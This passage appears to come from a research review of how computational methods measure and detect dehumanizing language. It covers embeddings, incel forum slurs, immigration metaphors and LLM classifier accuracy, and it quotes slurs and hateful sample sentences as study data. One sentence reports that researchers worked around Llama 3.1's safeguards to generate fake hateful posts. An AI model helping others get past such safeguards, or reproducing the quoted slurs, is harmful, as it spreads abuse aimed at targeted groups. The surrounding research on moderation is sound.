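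*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) examines a popular bias score that compares how close typically Black and typically White names are to pleasant and unpleasant words. Across regions, the score correlated with other indicators of racial bias, but the frequency of Black names relative to White ones explained all of these correlations. Vectors tend to group rare words with unpleasant ones, so a group that people seldom mention can look disliked. Word frequency also affects newer language models. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that with BERT, a model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, cosine similarity understates the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgments.

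This objection mostly does not affect the contrast between "gay" and "homosexual", because paragraph averages and verb scores also rate "homosexual" lower and do not use vectors. The claim that "homosexual" was closer to vermin has no such support. Only three of the 93,977 paragraphs mentioned vermin explicitly, and all three criticized the comparison.

### When the seven measures disagree

*A linguistic analysis of dehumanization toward substance use across three decades* (Giorgi, Habib and colleagues, 2023) applied the same seven measures to drug-related words in the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2020. "Marijuana" improved on five measures and worsened on none, which is consistent with the growth in public support for legalization over the same period. Results for "addict" were mixed. Its paragraphs became more pleasant, but the words nearest to it became less pleasant. The dominance of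 those words rose, while the share of high-agency verbs used with "addict" fell.

The researchers scored each word by adding 1 for every measure that improved and subtracting 1 for every measure that worsened, so "addict" got +2 and "marijuana" got +5. The tally is easy to read, but three of the seven measures concern negative evaluation and only one concerns vermin, so a propaganda campaign that compared a group with rats while praising its energy and cunning could get a positive score.

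The choice of lexicon also affects the results. Names of drugs have low pleasantness ratings, which lowers the score of any paragraph about drugs. Giorgi and colleagues also tried a list of positive-emotion words that contains no drug terms, and the trends from the two lexicons agreed for six of eight keywords. For "cocaine", the trend reversed from worsening to improving. A paragraph about a Rhode Island heroin dealer who took his best clients to dinner and bought them birthday presents scored 0.72, and it would be hard to score accurately with either lexicon.

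### Ten million posts from an incel forum

Newspapers rarely dehumanize people openly. *A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse* (Baes, Raszewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a much harsher source, the forum Incels.is. Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", belong to an online subculture of mostly men who blame women for their lack of romantic and sexual relationships. The paper analyzes 10.3 million forum posts from 2018 to 2024 to test whether they dehumanize women more than men.

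They replaced the framework's vermin vector with an animal centroid, the average vector of a long list of animal names, because insults on such forums draw on many animals. They also added an index of mind denial, which measures how far a label lies from the average vector of the Mind Perception Dictionary's terms for thinking and feeling. To measure pleasantness, they averaged the ratings of words within five places of a label, whereas Mendelsohn and colleagues had used the whole paragraph.

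They used BERT instead of word2vec, training a separate copy on each year's posts and averaging a word's vectors over all its appearances that year. For the missing last word in "Women deserve to be ___", the standard model's top prediction was "happy", with probability 0.13, while the copy trained on the 2024 posts predicted "raped", at 0.56.

The researchers compared 60 terms for women with 39 terms for men. The women's list mixes ordinary words such as "woman", "mother" and "she" with forum slurs such as "foid" and "roastie". The men's list includes "man" and "guy" along with "incel", "chad" (an attractive, sexually successful man) and "cuck". The researchers scored each term on each index for each year. The table gives the difference between terms for women and terms for men in standard deviations. A positive number means the terms for women scored as more dehumanized.

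| Index | Difference, women minus men | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disgust | 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.62 |
| Animal likeness | 0.14 | −0.23 to 0.52 |
| Mind denial | −0.06 | −0.44 to 0.32 |
| Agency denial | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.27 |

None of the four differences is reliable. Across all four indices combined, women's terms scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than men's, with a one-sided *p* of .033. The researchers had predicted the direction in advance, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the result depends on it because the 95 percent interval (−0.01 to 0.21) includes zero. The gap between women and men did not change reliably over the years either.

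The paper's text contradicts its table on negative evaluation. According to the text, women's terms score slightly more negatively than men's on both main indices. But higher numbers mean a more positive evaluation, and the table gives women's terms the higher average on both indices, 0.57 against 0.56 for the pleasantness of nearby words and 0.24 against 0.23 for the attitude implied by verbs. The reported *p*-values, .145 and .024, also fit a test of whether women's terms are more positive. A test of whether they are more negative would give about .86 and .98. Unless the signs in the table are reversed, these two indices give no evidence that forum users write more negatively about women than about men.

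### Why the missing difference matters

If researchers can barely separate women from men on a forum known for its misogyny, a reassuring score from a less extreme source is weak evidence. Such a weak separation could have several explanations, which have different consequences for a monitor.

One explanation is that the forum really does dehumanize both groups. In an earlier study of the forum's metaphors, which Baes and colleagues cite, Bogetić and colleagues found that about 52 percent of the dehumanizing metaphors targeted women, 27 percent incels themselves and 21 percent other men. Posters often describe themselves as subhuman because of their looks. If so, the small gap is partly accurate. A gap between two groups cannot reveal hostility toward both. Baes and colleagues favor this reading and call dehumanization a baseline of the forum.

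They did not compare the forum with any other source, though, so their data cannot establish a baseline. A pleasantness score of 0.57 is above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 1, but common English words lean toward the pleasant end, so ordinary writing might score higher still. Mendelsohn and colleagues, by contrast, used the word "American" for comparison.

Another explanation is that the indices miss the ways in which the forum dehumanizes women. Baes and colleagues say that their indices cannot capture coined slurs, threats or the stories that posters tell about women. In *The incel lexicon*, Gothard, Dewhurst and colleagues (2021) had already traced an extensive coded vocabulary of misogyny through about three million Reddit comments. The slur "foid", from "femoid", blends "female" with "humanoid" or "android", so the word itself denies women's humanity. But Baes and colleagues used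 it as a label for women, and their indices score the words around a label, not the label itself. "Women want equal pay" and the dehumanizing "Foids want equal pay" therefore get the same pleasantness score.

The researchers did find that posters' terms for women shifted over the years from general ones like "girl" and "female" toward derogatory ones like "foid" and "whore". This shift can be measured simply by counting words, and it is probably the study's most useful finding for early warning, since the gaps on the more elaborate indices did not change over time.

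The comparison also has less data behind it than the 10.3 million posts suggest, because the statistics compare only 99 terms. A difference can be reliable only if it holds across terms as different as "mother" and "roastie", so the intervals are wide. For moral disgust, the data are compatible with women's terms scoring anywhere from slightly lower than men's to 0.6 standard deviations higher. The study therefore does not show that women and men are treated alike.

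The measures also disagree about trends over time. From 2018 to 2024, the pleasantness of words within five places of a label fell, for women's and men's terms alike, and the attitude implied by verbs became less favorable. Over the same period, the pleasantness of the 500 nearest words in the vector space rose. Changing the lexicon did not remove the disagreement, because the words beside the labels became less pleasant under either set of ratings. Baes and colleagues trust the measures taken from the sentences themselves and treat the neighboring vectors as a record of broader shifts in meaning. This is reasonable, but an analyst with only the vectors would have reported an improvement.

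The researchers used a separate model for each year and did not align the models, so a rise in similarity from 0.25 one year to 0.28 the next may reflect a difference between the models rather than a change in the language. Only the gap between groups within a year can be compared across years, and that gap would not show whether a forum was becoming crueler to everyone.

### The same method in Slovene

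Nearly all of this work is on English text. Caporusso, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Analysis of the Dehumanisation of Migrants from Syria and Ukraine*, applied the framework to Slovene news. They collected about 8,500 articles mentioning migrants or refugees from August 2015 to April 2016, when many people were fleeing the war in Syria, and about as many from February 2022 to March 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They translated the word lists and reduced each word to its dictionary form, because Slovene words take many endings. They also dropped disease words from the disgust list, because the Covid-19 pandemic began between the two periods and would have distorted the comparison.

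They expected the earlier coverage to be more dehumanizing, because European media had often presented the arrivals of 2015 as a threat and had welcomed Ukrainians. Instead, the similarity between migrants and disgust rose from −0.036 to 0.033, and the similarity between migrants and vermin rose from 0.064 to 0.100. Because not all the coverage from 2022 and 2023 was about Ukrainians, the researchers split it into paragraphs that mentioned Ukraine and paragraphs that did not. The Ukraine paragraphs were more positive in tone and associated migrants less with disgust (0.038 against 0.068), but they associated migrants more with vermin (0.162 against 0.056).

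Caporusso and colleagues concluded that the news dehumanized Ukrainians less than other migrants, and treated the vermin result as inconclusive because it was not statistically significant (*p* = .164). But the vermin gap is the largest in the study, and a smaller gap of 0.030 on disgust was highly significant. To test the vermin gap, the researchers drew 1,000 random words that appeared in both collections and, in each collection, subtracted each word's similarity to the vermin vector from its similarity to the migrant vector. They then compared the two sets of 1,000 differences with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. This method avoids having to align the two vector spaces, but it does not test the gap in cosine similarity that the study reports, so a large gap can be non-significant and a small one significant.

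A native speaker also read the paragraphs with the most extreme pleasantness scores. The scores were mostly right for the most positive paragraphs. But of the 20 paragraphs each method rated most negative, only 9 of the lexicon's picks and 7 of a neural model's were hostile to migrants. Others described migrants' suffering sympathetically but scored as negative because they used words like "war" and "lose". Mendelsohn and colleagues had found the same problem in reports of anti-gay violence.

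The Slovene word for "animal" was among the ten words nearest to "migrant" in the Ukraine paragraphs. Some articles may have described families fleeing with their pets, or compared refugees with animals. The similarity score would be high in either case, so researchers would have to read the original sentences to tell which it was.

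## How are metaphors that liken people to vermin, floods or cargo detected?

A vermin vector gives a group's name one score for a whole year of text, so it cannot show which sentences make the comparison. Searching for words such as "vermin" and "rats" finds only the open insults, and most metaphors use ordinary words. "Rain poured into the cellar" and "Northerners poured into the city" share a verb, but only the second is a metaphor, because its subject is people. "Infest" and "swarm" are also literal when the subject is moths or bees.

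Card, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, built word lists for the themes of American speeches about immigration, starting from words that appear more often around immigrants than around people in general. The only dehumanizing metaphor that emerged was the flood or tide. Historians had long noticed animal and cargo metaphors in the same debates, but these did not have enough distinctive words of their own.

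Researchers who study these comparisons usually start from conceptual metaphor theory, George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's 1980 argument that people understand abstract things in terms of concrete ones. In "a wave of immigration", water is the source domain, the concrete thing used to describe immigration, which is the target domain. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, point out that each source domain suggests its own remedy. If immigrants are water, the country is a container and the answer is a stronger wall. If they are vermin or parasites, extermination starts to seem reasonable. An early warning system therefore needs to identify which metaphor is spreading, since increased talk of "waves" or "infestations" may point to very different policies.

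### Hiding the group's name

Card and colleagues measured these metaphors without searching the text for particular words. They trained classifiers to pick out the roughly 200,000 speeches about immigration from more than 17 million congressional speeches given between 1880 and 2020. In those speeches, they replaced each mention of immigrants with a gap. They then used BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, to estimate the probability that each word in its vocabulary would fill the gap. They had compiled lists of words for animals, cargo, disease, floods and tides, machines, and vermin. A sentence's score for a category is the sum of the probabilities of that category's words.

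With the group's name hidden, the sentence "Trucks dumped another load of northerners at the border" becomes "Trucks dumped another load of ___ at the border." Suppose the model gives "goods" a probability of 0.11, "cargo" 0.09 and "freight" 0.02, for a total cargo score of 0.22. If "cattle" gets 0.04 and "sheep" 0.01, the animal score is 0.05, and if the other four categories add 0.01 between them, the overall score is 0.28. The remaining 0.72 goes to words outside the lists, such as "gravel" and "people". For "The committee heard from ___ on Tuesday", the overall score might be 0.002.

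To compare two parties, the researchers averaged the scores of each party's sentences and took the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two averages. With averages of 0.020 and 0.016, the ratio is 1.25 and its logarithm is about 0.22.

One real sentence that scored high for cargo was about a bill "to prevent the dumping of undesirable ___ into this country". Another, which scored high for animals, was "the herding of these ___ into stockades is pictured". The second seems to describe how someone else treated immigrants, and the speaker may well have been protesting. A literal sentence such as "The ship carried ___ to New York" should also score high for cargo. The method measures how closely a sentence resembles sentences about animals or freight, and a sentence can resemble them for several reasons.

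Three of the researchers checked the method by judging whether an animal word could plausibly fill the gap in a sample of sentences. Their agreement was moderate (alpha 0.59), and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with the logarithm of the model's probabilities. This is good evidence that BERT fills gaps much as a reader would, at least for animals, but it is not evidence of what speakers had in mind. *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)* (2025), which adapts the method to measure how far writers merge their identity with a group's, therefore goes further than the check supports when it credits the method with uncovering how speakers subconsciously frame a topic.

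Over the past two decades, Republicans' mentions of immigrants scored significantly higher than Democrats', both overall and in most of the six categories. A century earlier, the parties barely differed in how they described immigration. Before the First World War, sentences about Chinese immigrants scored slightly but significantly higher than sentences about Europeans. In this century, sentences about Mexican immigrants have scored higher than those about Europeans.

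Card and colleagues also classified each speech as favorable, hostile or neutral. On average, Congress was hostile to immigration from 1880 to 1940 and has been favorable since the early 1950s, although Republicans are now about as negative as the average member was in the 1920s. The researchers found no rise in hostile speeches before the Emergency Quota Act of 1921, which sharply restricted immigration, because Congress had already been hostile for four decades. This result is especially useful for early warning because it shows that an observer waiting for a surge in hostile speeches would not have anticipated the law.

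### Seven source domains in 400,000 tweets

The masked-word method works by hiding the mention of a group, so it cannot be used on the many online posts that discuss immigration without naming immigrants. Mendelsohn and Budak designed a method that scores any tweet against seven metaphorical source domains: animals, vermin, parasites, physical pressure, water, commodities and war.

One half of the method looks for words. A large language model, GPT-4o in the main analysis, reads the tweet along with short descriptions of the seven domains, then lists each metaphorical word and its domain. The tweet's word score for a domain is

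*number of metaphors from the domain* / ln(*number of words* + 1).

"Northerners are pouring into our city" has six words and one water metaphor, so its score is 1 / ln(6 + 1), or 0.51. The logarithm reduces the penalty for length. Two metaphors give a score of 0.91 in an eight-word tweet and 0.54 in a forty-word one. Dividing by the number of words instead would give the short tweet five times the score of the long one.

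The other half of the score measures metaphor spread over the whole passage. Mendelsohn and Budak wrote 104 "carrier sentences" that contain little besides a metaphor, such as "They pour in" for water and "They hunt them down" for animals. They averaged the sentence embeddings for each domain and took the cosine similarity between that average and the tweet's embedding. They had first tried embedding only the domain's name, but "water" gave higher scores to tweets about migrants literally crossing the sea. The final score is the sum of the two halves, so the tweet about northerners would score 0.86 if its similarity to the water sentences were 0.35.

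To test the scores, the researchers had about eight people label each of 1,600 tweets. The correct score for a tweet was the share of labelers who saw a metaphor in it. Agreement was low (alpha 0.32, against 0.67 between the two researchers in a pilot). Mendelsohn and Budak expected this because readers differ in what they notice. That variation is a fair reason to score metaphor by degree, but it also makes the standard for testing the method rather noisy.

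The table shows each half's ROC-AUC, counting a tweet as metaphorical if at least 30 percent of its annotators did. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen metaphorical tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen literal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Source domain | Language model alone | Embeddings alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Animals | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
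| Parasites | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| War | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Vermin | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Commodities | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Physical pressure | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The language model is excellent at detecting water metaphors but little better than chance at detecting vermin metaphors, which have the worst history. Mismatched definitions may be part of the reason. The annotators' instructions gave "dirty", "diseased" and "virus" as examples of vermin language, while the model's prompt described only small animals that spread disease or destroy property. A monitor that relied on this prompt would be best at detecting water metaphors, the mildest kind.

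The researchers then scored 400,000 tweets about immigration that Americans posted in 2018 and 2019. Conservatives' tweets scored higher than liberals' in all seven domains. The gap was widest for war and water and narrowest for the three creature domains (animals, vermin and parasites), although this ranking partly reflects scale. Relative to the variation the regression left unexplained, the gap is about 0.14 for both war and vermin and 0.21 for water. More extreme conservatives used more metaphors from every domain. More extreme liberals used fewer water and commodity metaphors but more creature metaphors.

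Tweets with creature metaphors also got slightly more retweets, especially when the author was liberal. A one-unit rise in a creature score was associated with roughly 1 to 1.6 percent more retweets for liberal authors and less than 1 percent more for conservatives. The data do not show who retweeted or why.

Mendelsohn and Budak read the highest-scoring liberal tweets. Some used the metaphors straightforwardly, calling migrants a wave. Others were sympathetic ("they hunt them like animals, they cage them like animals"), quoted opponents to condemn them, or turned the insult on a politician. Of three high-scoring vermin tweets they print, one reports that an official had compared immigration policy to pest control, and another criticizes the president for talking of an infestation. Like the earlier measures, this score does not separate condemnation from abuse. Comparisons with animals or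 machines can also be praise, as in "strong like a lion," an example given by Assenmacher and colleagues.

### Worn-out metaphors

Many people who write "a wave of immigration" probably don't have water in mind. Mendelsohn and Budak acknowledge that the phrase has become conventional, and supporters of immigration use it too. Counting it as dehumanizing would inflate the scores of nearly everyone who writes about immigration.

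Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann (2026), in *Not all ANIMALs are equal*, reanalyzed the same tweets to separate metaphors that share a source domain, such as water or animals. They trained a model to identify each metaphor's semantic frame, the type of situation that a word evokes. "Flood" evokes filling, which suggests something that must be stopped before it overflows, while "wave" and "tide" evoke a quantity or a feature of the landscape. Among water metaphors, conservatives typically used "flooding" and "overflow", and liberals "trickle" and "streams". Among animal metaphors, conservatives favored words like "swarm" and "nest", while liberals wrote about people being hunted or treated like animals. Separating the frames avoids many of the false alarms caused by "wave" and shows why a single score for animal metaphors mixes hostility with sympathy.

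Otmakhova and colleagues also had to distinguish framing metaphors from mere figures of speech. They reasoned that a figure of speech is about equally common whatever the topic, so they compared two collections of text with a log-likelihood ratio, 2 Σ *O* ln(*O*/*E*), where *O* is how often a metaphor occurs in a collection and *E* is how often it would occur if the rate were the same in both. The ratio is 0 when the rates are equal. If flood metaphors appeared 60 times in 10,000 sentences about northerners and 50 times in 100,000 sentences about other things, the expected counts at a common rate would be 10 and 100. The ratio would be 2 × (60 ln 6 + 50 ln 0.5), or about 146, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

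This works for a general idiom like "the ministry argued", which treats disagreement as a fight on any topic. It works less well for "a wave of immigration", a stock phrase that the test would count as a framing metaphor because it is much more common in writing about immigration than elsewhere. Comparing the same outlet over time would be a better guide, since the use of an idiom should stay steady, while a campaign raises the count.

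Discarding worn-out metaphors entirely would also be a mistake. Mendelsohn and Budak cite an experiment in which reading a water metaphor increased support for a border wall, and others in which extreme metaphors backfired because readers noticed them and grew suspicious. A phrase that nobody notices may shift opinion more than an insult does, even if it is weaker evidence of the writer's attitude.

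Language models make the idiom problem worse by finding too many metaphors. On a test in which only 22 percent of the words were metaphorical, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 had F1 scores of 0.33 and 0.34, compared with 0.77 for the small model that Otmakhova and colleagues trained. When they asked Claude to find water metaphors in tweets unlikely to contain any, it listed nearly the same frames as it had for tweets with water metaphors. Its examples either lacked water metaphors or did not appear in the text. Newer models have surpassed Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5, but the test is worth repeating on any model used for monitoring. Asking for specific words from one tweet at a time, as Mendelsohn and Budak did, at least lets a program check that each word appears in the tweet.

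### Words newer than the list

A fixed list of source domains also goes out of date. For *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected more than 22 million English Twitter replies containing the word "bot" from 2007 to 2022, and trained a classifier that identified over 9 million as accusations. Such accusations became much more common around 2017. The word originally meant an automated account, but the researchers concluded that people now use it mainly to deny that the person they are arguing with is human. The essayist Kyle Saunders goes further in *The New Dehumanization* (October 2026), arguing that the label can give its users an excuse to deny their opponents the consideration owed to a human being.

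The use of "NPC" has changed in a similar way. In video games, a non-player character is one that no human controls and that exists for the players' use. According to World of Weird Things' *why we're all becoming equally worthless* (2025), some enthusiasts for AI in the workplace now apply the term to employees.

"Bot" and "NPC" are both mechanistic dehumanization, and both methods would probably miss them. None of Mendelsohn and Budak's seven domains covers machines, so the language model would label "bot" as "none". Card and colleagues do have a machine category, but it contains only words already in BERT's vocabulary. In "The NPCs are voting again", the insult also replaces the group's name, so their method has no mention to hide. Adding "NPCs" to the list of names would not help, because the method would then hide the insult and score only the rest of the sentence, which is harmless.

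*Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types* (Leto, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require anyone to list source domains in advance. It pairs each verb in a text with nearby nouns and uses a language model to classify the verb as metaphorical or not. The model then describes what the metaphor implies about the problem, its cause, who is to blame and what to do. A clustering program groups metaphors with similar implications, and penalizes groups that mix different kinds of target or different physical patterns, such as motion and force. The method's F1 score fell from 0.82 on a standard benchmark to 0.64 on 100 examples from Mendelsohn and Budak's tweets. Because it considers only verbs, it could find a new way of saying that northerners "pour in", but would miss nouns used as insults, such as "bot" and "NPC".

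Another response is to let the detector look up words. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning, such as "Android" for people of low status. Five commercial moderation services caught between 0 and 26 percent of sentences containing such terms. A small open model caught 62 percent, and 93 percent after the researchers trained it to search the web for doubtful words. On terms that had been unfamiliar to it, its rate rose from 52 to 94 percent. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger and more recent model, caught 92 percent without searching.

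These figures cover toxic language in general, including sexual slang and hints at crime, so we can conclude little from them about dehumanization in particular. The test also favors detectors that can search the web. Cui and colleagues counted a term as toxic only if the first page of search results showed a toxic meaning, so these detectors can see much the same evidence that decided the answer. A code word still confined to a private channel, with no web page explaining it, would not have made the list, and a search would not help anyone recognize it.

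## How reliably can classifiers and language models flag a single post?

Deciding whether to remove a post or send it to an investigator requires a judgment about that particular post. Researchers can train a classifier on posts that people have labeled, or they can ask a large language model to classify the post. They check both methods against human labels, so the accuracy figures are only as reliable as those labels.

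### What the labels cover

For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2021) repeatedly had annotators write entries that would fool a hate speech classifier, then retrained the classifier on those entries. This produced about 41,000 entries. Each hateful entry is labeled as derogation, animosity, threatening language, support for hateful groups or events, or dehumanization. Only 906 usable entries are labeled as dehumanization, which mostly covers calling people rats, insects, germs and the like.

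Engelmann's set has 918 passages, about half from film and television subtitles and half from political forums. Two annotators counted a passage as dehumanizing if it contained a negative evaluation of a group, denial of agency, moral disgust, an animal metaphor or objectification. They agreed on only 55 dehumanizing passages, 23 of which were animal metaphors.

Assenmacher and colleagues built a set of 8,000 English and 8,000 German posts, drawn from posts that resembled survey items, posts in older datasets, or fake examples written by the language model Llama 3.1 after they worked around its safeguards. Three crowdworkers read each post and highlighted any part that compared people to animals or objects (explicit dehumanization) or denied them human traits (implicit).

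The definitions differ enough that a sentence can count as dehumanizing in one set and not in another. The table applies each set's written definition to four invented sentences.

| Sentence | Vidgen and colleagues | Engelmann | Assenmacher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Northerners are rats" | yes | yes | yes, explicit animalistic |
| "Northerners have no morals" | no, derogation | yes | yes, implicit animalistic |
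| "I can't stand northerners" | no, derogation | yes | no |
| "One northerner is as good as another" | probably not | unclear | yes, implicit mechanistic |

A classifier that learned Engelmann's definition perfectly would therefore make many mistakes on the entries by Vidgen and colleagues, because it would flag entries that express only dislike. The definitions agree only on blatant animal insults, which make up much of the available data. Joshi (2024), for example, collected Reddit posts containing any of 75 words that people use to liken others to animals, and annotators judged 6,884 of 10,638 to be dehumanizing.

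### How far annotators agree

People also disagree when they apply the same definition. Engelmann's annotators had an alpha of 0.48 on their first 600 passages. After they discussed their differences, their alpha on the remaining 318 was 0.49. Leaving out passages that either annotator had marked "not sure" raised both figures to about 0.55.

Among the posts that Assenmacher and colleagues collected as candidates for explicit dehumanization, agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.39 in English and 0.48 in German. Annotators agreed best on comparisons with animals (0.58) and worst on whether a post called people "subhuman" (0.28). For implicit animalistic dehumanization, alpha was 0.29 in English and 0.52 in German, and for the implicit mechanistic form it was 0.29 in both languages. The researchers point out that every post was already a plausible candidate, which makes agreement harder,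 and that many posts make little sense without context. For example, "they're actually maggots over there" in one English post could be an insult or a literal remark about maggots.

An alpha of 0.39 implies that three annotators would split two to one on roughly 44 percent of posts, and on each of those posts one changed vote could have reversed the label. A majority of annotators found explicit dehumanization in about 40 percent of the English candidates. If each annotator said yes at that rate, two of them would disagree by chance on 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 percent of posts. An alpha of 0.39 means that actual disagreement was 61 percent of that, or about 29 percent. Two of the three possible pairs disagree in a two-to-one split, so dividing 29 percent by two-thirds gives the share of split posts, about 44 percent.

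Now suppose that a fourth annotator from the same pool labels the posts. Let *q* be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator says yes to a given post, and let *u* = *q*(1 − *q*). The fourth annotator then matches the majority of the other three with probability

1 − *u* − 4*u*².

The disagreement rate is the average of 2*u*, so *u* averages about 0.146, and it cannot exceed 0.25 for any post. The fourth annotator would therefore match the majority on between 71 percent of posts, if the doubt is concentrated in some of them, and 77 percent, if it is spread evenly. A program that matched the majority on 75 percent of these posts would be doing about as well as a person. One that matched it on 90 percent would be better than a person at predicting the majority vote, but not necessarily better at recognizing dehumanization.

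Assenmacher and colleagues ran their final tests against labels from three of the researchers instead of the crowd's votes. The three initially agreed about as often as the crowdworkers had, then settled their differences over several rounds of discussion. This gives a cleaner standard, but it is the consensus of three people who had written the guidelines together.

### Telling dehumanization from other hate

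Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hate Speech*, tested four language models on the 906 dehumanizing entries in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset, along with 906 other entries. In the easier of two tests, the other entries came at random from the rest of the dataset, and 492 of them were not hateful. In the harder test, the other entries were all hateful but of another type, mostly derogation.

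The simplest prompt asked a model to name the groups in a text and say whether the author dehumanized each one. Two longer prompts included five examples of dehumanization and asked for one of three answers, "blatant", "subtle" or "none". One of these also asked for an explanation. The researchers scored these answers twice, once counting only "blatant" as a yes and once counting "subtle" too. The table gives the percentage of entries each model got right with the simple prompt and with its best-scoring setting, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

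| Model | Mixed text, simple prompt | Mixed text, best setting | Other hate, simple prompt | Other hate, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8 | 84.6 | 54.2 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 72.7 | 55.2 | 68.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4 | 67.4 | 57.8 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.3 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 50.3 |

Claude did much better than the others, and Mistral and GPT-4.1 mini were the two that stayed near chance on the harder test. F1 scores make the weak results look better than they are. In a test where half the entries are dehumanizing, a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. Most of the F1 scores on the harder test are between 0.60 and 0.69, so they are weak evidence of skill.

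Using the reported scores, we calculated how many entries Claude flagged in the harder test. With the simple prompt, it flagged 875 of the 906 dehumanizing entries and 799 of the 906 entries with other kinds of hate. In its best setting, it flagged 833 of the dehumanizing entries and 318, or about a third, of the others.

Claude's accuracy seems to have improved from 54.2 to 78.4 percent because it could give a third answer, "subtle", which was counted as a no. Claude put much of the ordinary hate in that category. Saffari and colleagues attribute the improvement to the examples in the prompt, but when they counted "subtle" as a yes, accuracy with the same examples was only 53.9 percent, slightly worse than with no examples.

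These "subtle" answers may not have been mistakes. Many entries labeled as derogation call a group stupid or immoral, which Haslam's model counts as animalistic dehumanization, so Claude may have been applying a broader definition than the one used for the labels. The test can't settle this, because Vidgen and colleagues gave each hateful entry only one type and mostly reserved "dehumanization" for blatant cases.

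Other errors are harder to defend. When its prompt included examples, Claude labeled as "blatant" both a threat to beat up the next member of a group the writer met and a complaint that "illegals and refugees" were getting public money. Strong language and stigmatizing words seem to have triggered the flag. A joke whose punchline was that a dog is smarter than a member of some group went undetected under two of the three prompts.

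The results for GPT-4.1 mini look suspicious. In one setting of the easier test, it flagged 422 of the 906 dehumanizing entries and also 422 of the other 906, more than half of which contained no hate. Even a weak model should do better, since harmless text is easy to distinguish from text that calls people vermin. Matching the model's answers to the wrong entries would produce this pattern, although there may be another reason. Assenmacher and colleagues found the larger GPT-4.1 to be among the better models in their own tests, so the figures in the table are poor evidence about GPT models in general.

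Saffari and colleagues also used the four components that Mendelsohn and colleagues had measured in newspapers to classify single entries. Vermin similarity classified 53.5 percent of entries correctly on the easier test and 55.1 percent on the harder one, and moral disgust did about as well. Negative evaluation and denial of agency were right for 48 to 50 percent of entries. A rule requiring all four components caught 3 of the 906 dehumanizing entries.

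The components may still work for their intended purpose of measuring large collections of text. On the harder test, the vermin feature flagged about 52 percent of dehumanizing entries and 42 percent of the others. That difference is too small to be useful for judging one post, but it would be unmistakable across 10,000 posts of each kind, because chance errors largely cancel out in a large sample. Errors caused by topic, word frequency and quotation do not cancel out, so those objections still apply to the corpus-level measures.

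### Errors that depend on the target

Saffari and colleagues compared Claude's and Mistral's errors across target groups on the harder test. Mistral wrongly flagged ordinary hate as dehumanizing especially often when it concerned gay men, Chinese people or trans people. Claude made fewer of these errors overall, but they were also more common for some of the same groups. Mistral missed more of the dehumanizing entries about refugees and South Asians, and Claude missed more of those about lesbians and immigrants. False flags were more common than misses for most groups.

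Mistral was an odd choice for the comparison, since Qwen was clearly more accurate. In both settings where Mistral did best, it flagged at least two thirds of the ordinary hate as dehumanizing, so its false flags for particular groups add to a general tendency to over-flag.

The error rates are also hard to compare between groups, because the researchers divided the errors by all the entries about a group, dehumanizing or not. Suppose 80 of 100 entries about northerners are ordinary hate, compared with 20 of 100 about southerners. A model that wrongly flags 35 percent of ordinary hate about each group would make 28 false flags for northerners and 7 for southerners. Its false-flag rate would look four times as high for northerners, even though it treats the groups identically. Saffari and colleagues report that the differences between groups are statistically significant, but those differences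 could still come from unequal shares of ordinary hate. Dividing false flags by the number of non-dehumanizing entries about each group, and misses by the number of dehumanizing ones, would rule out this explanation.

Some of the differences are probably real, since words that people use only about certain groups, such as "illegals", cause false flags. Missed posts are more worrying for a monitor than false flags. If a model overlooks dehumanizing posts about refugees, refugees will appear safer than they are, and an error that repeats every month will not show up as a sudden change in the trend.

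### Training on dehumanizing posts

Assenmacher and colleagues compared 14 methods on 800 test posts for each of their four types of dehumanization. Some were existing tools for detecting toxicity and hate speech, such as Google's Perspective API and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on abusive text. Others were language models, tested with instructions alone, with 20 examples in the prompt, or after further training on the labeled posts (fine-tuning).

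The toxicity tools did reasonably well on openly hostile animal comparisons, such as a post calling Indians a virus that nobody wants, but they tended to miss dehumanization without hostile words. One writer joked, "My dogs are Republicans too", explaining that when one barks for no reason, they all do. The joke has no rude words but portrays Republicans as a mindless pack, so a monitor built on a toxicity score would probably miss it.

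Training on the labeled posts helped. Averaged over the four types in English, the F1 scores were:

- 0.77 for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters
- 0.76 for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion
- 0.74 for a fine-tuned HateBERT
- 0.73 for GPT-4.1 with examples in the prompt

The small Llama model did almost as well as the large one and is far cheaper to run, which matters to an organization that processes millions of posts. These scores are also more informative than those on the balanced tests. Each type made up between an eighth and a third of the English candidates, so flagging everything would give an F1 score of at most 0.5.

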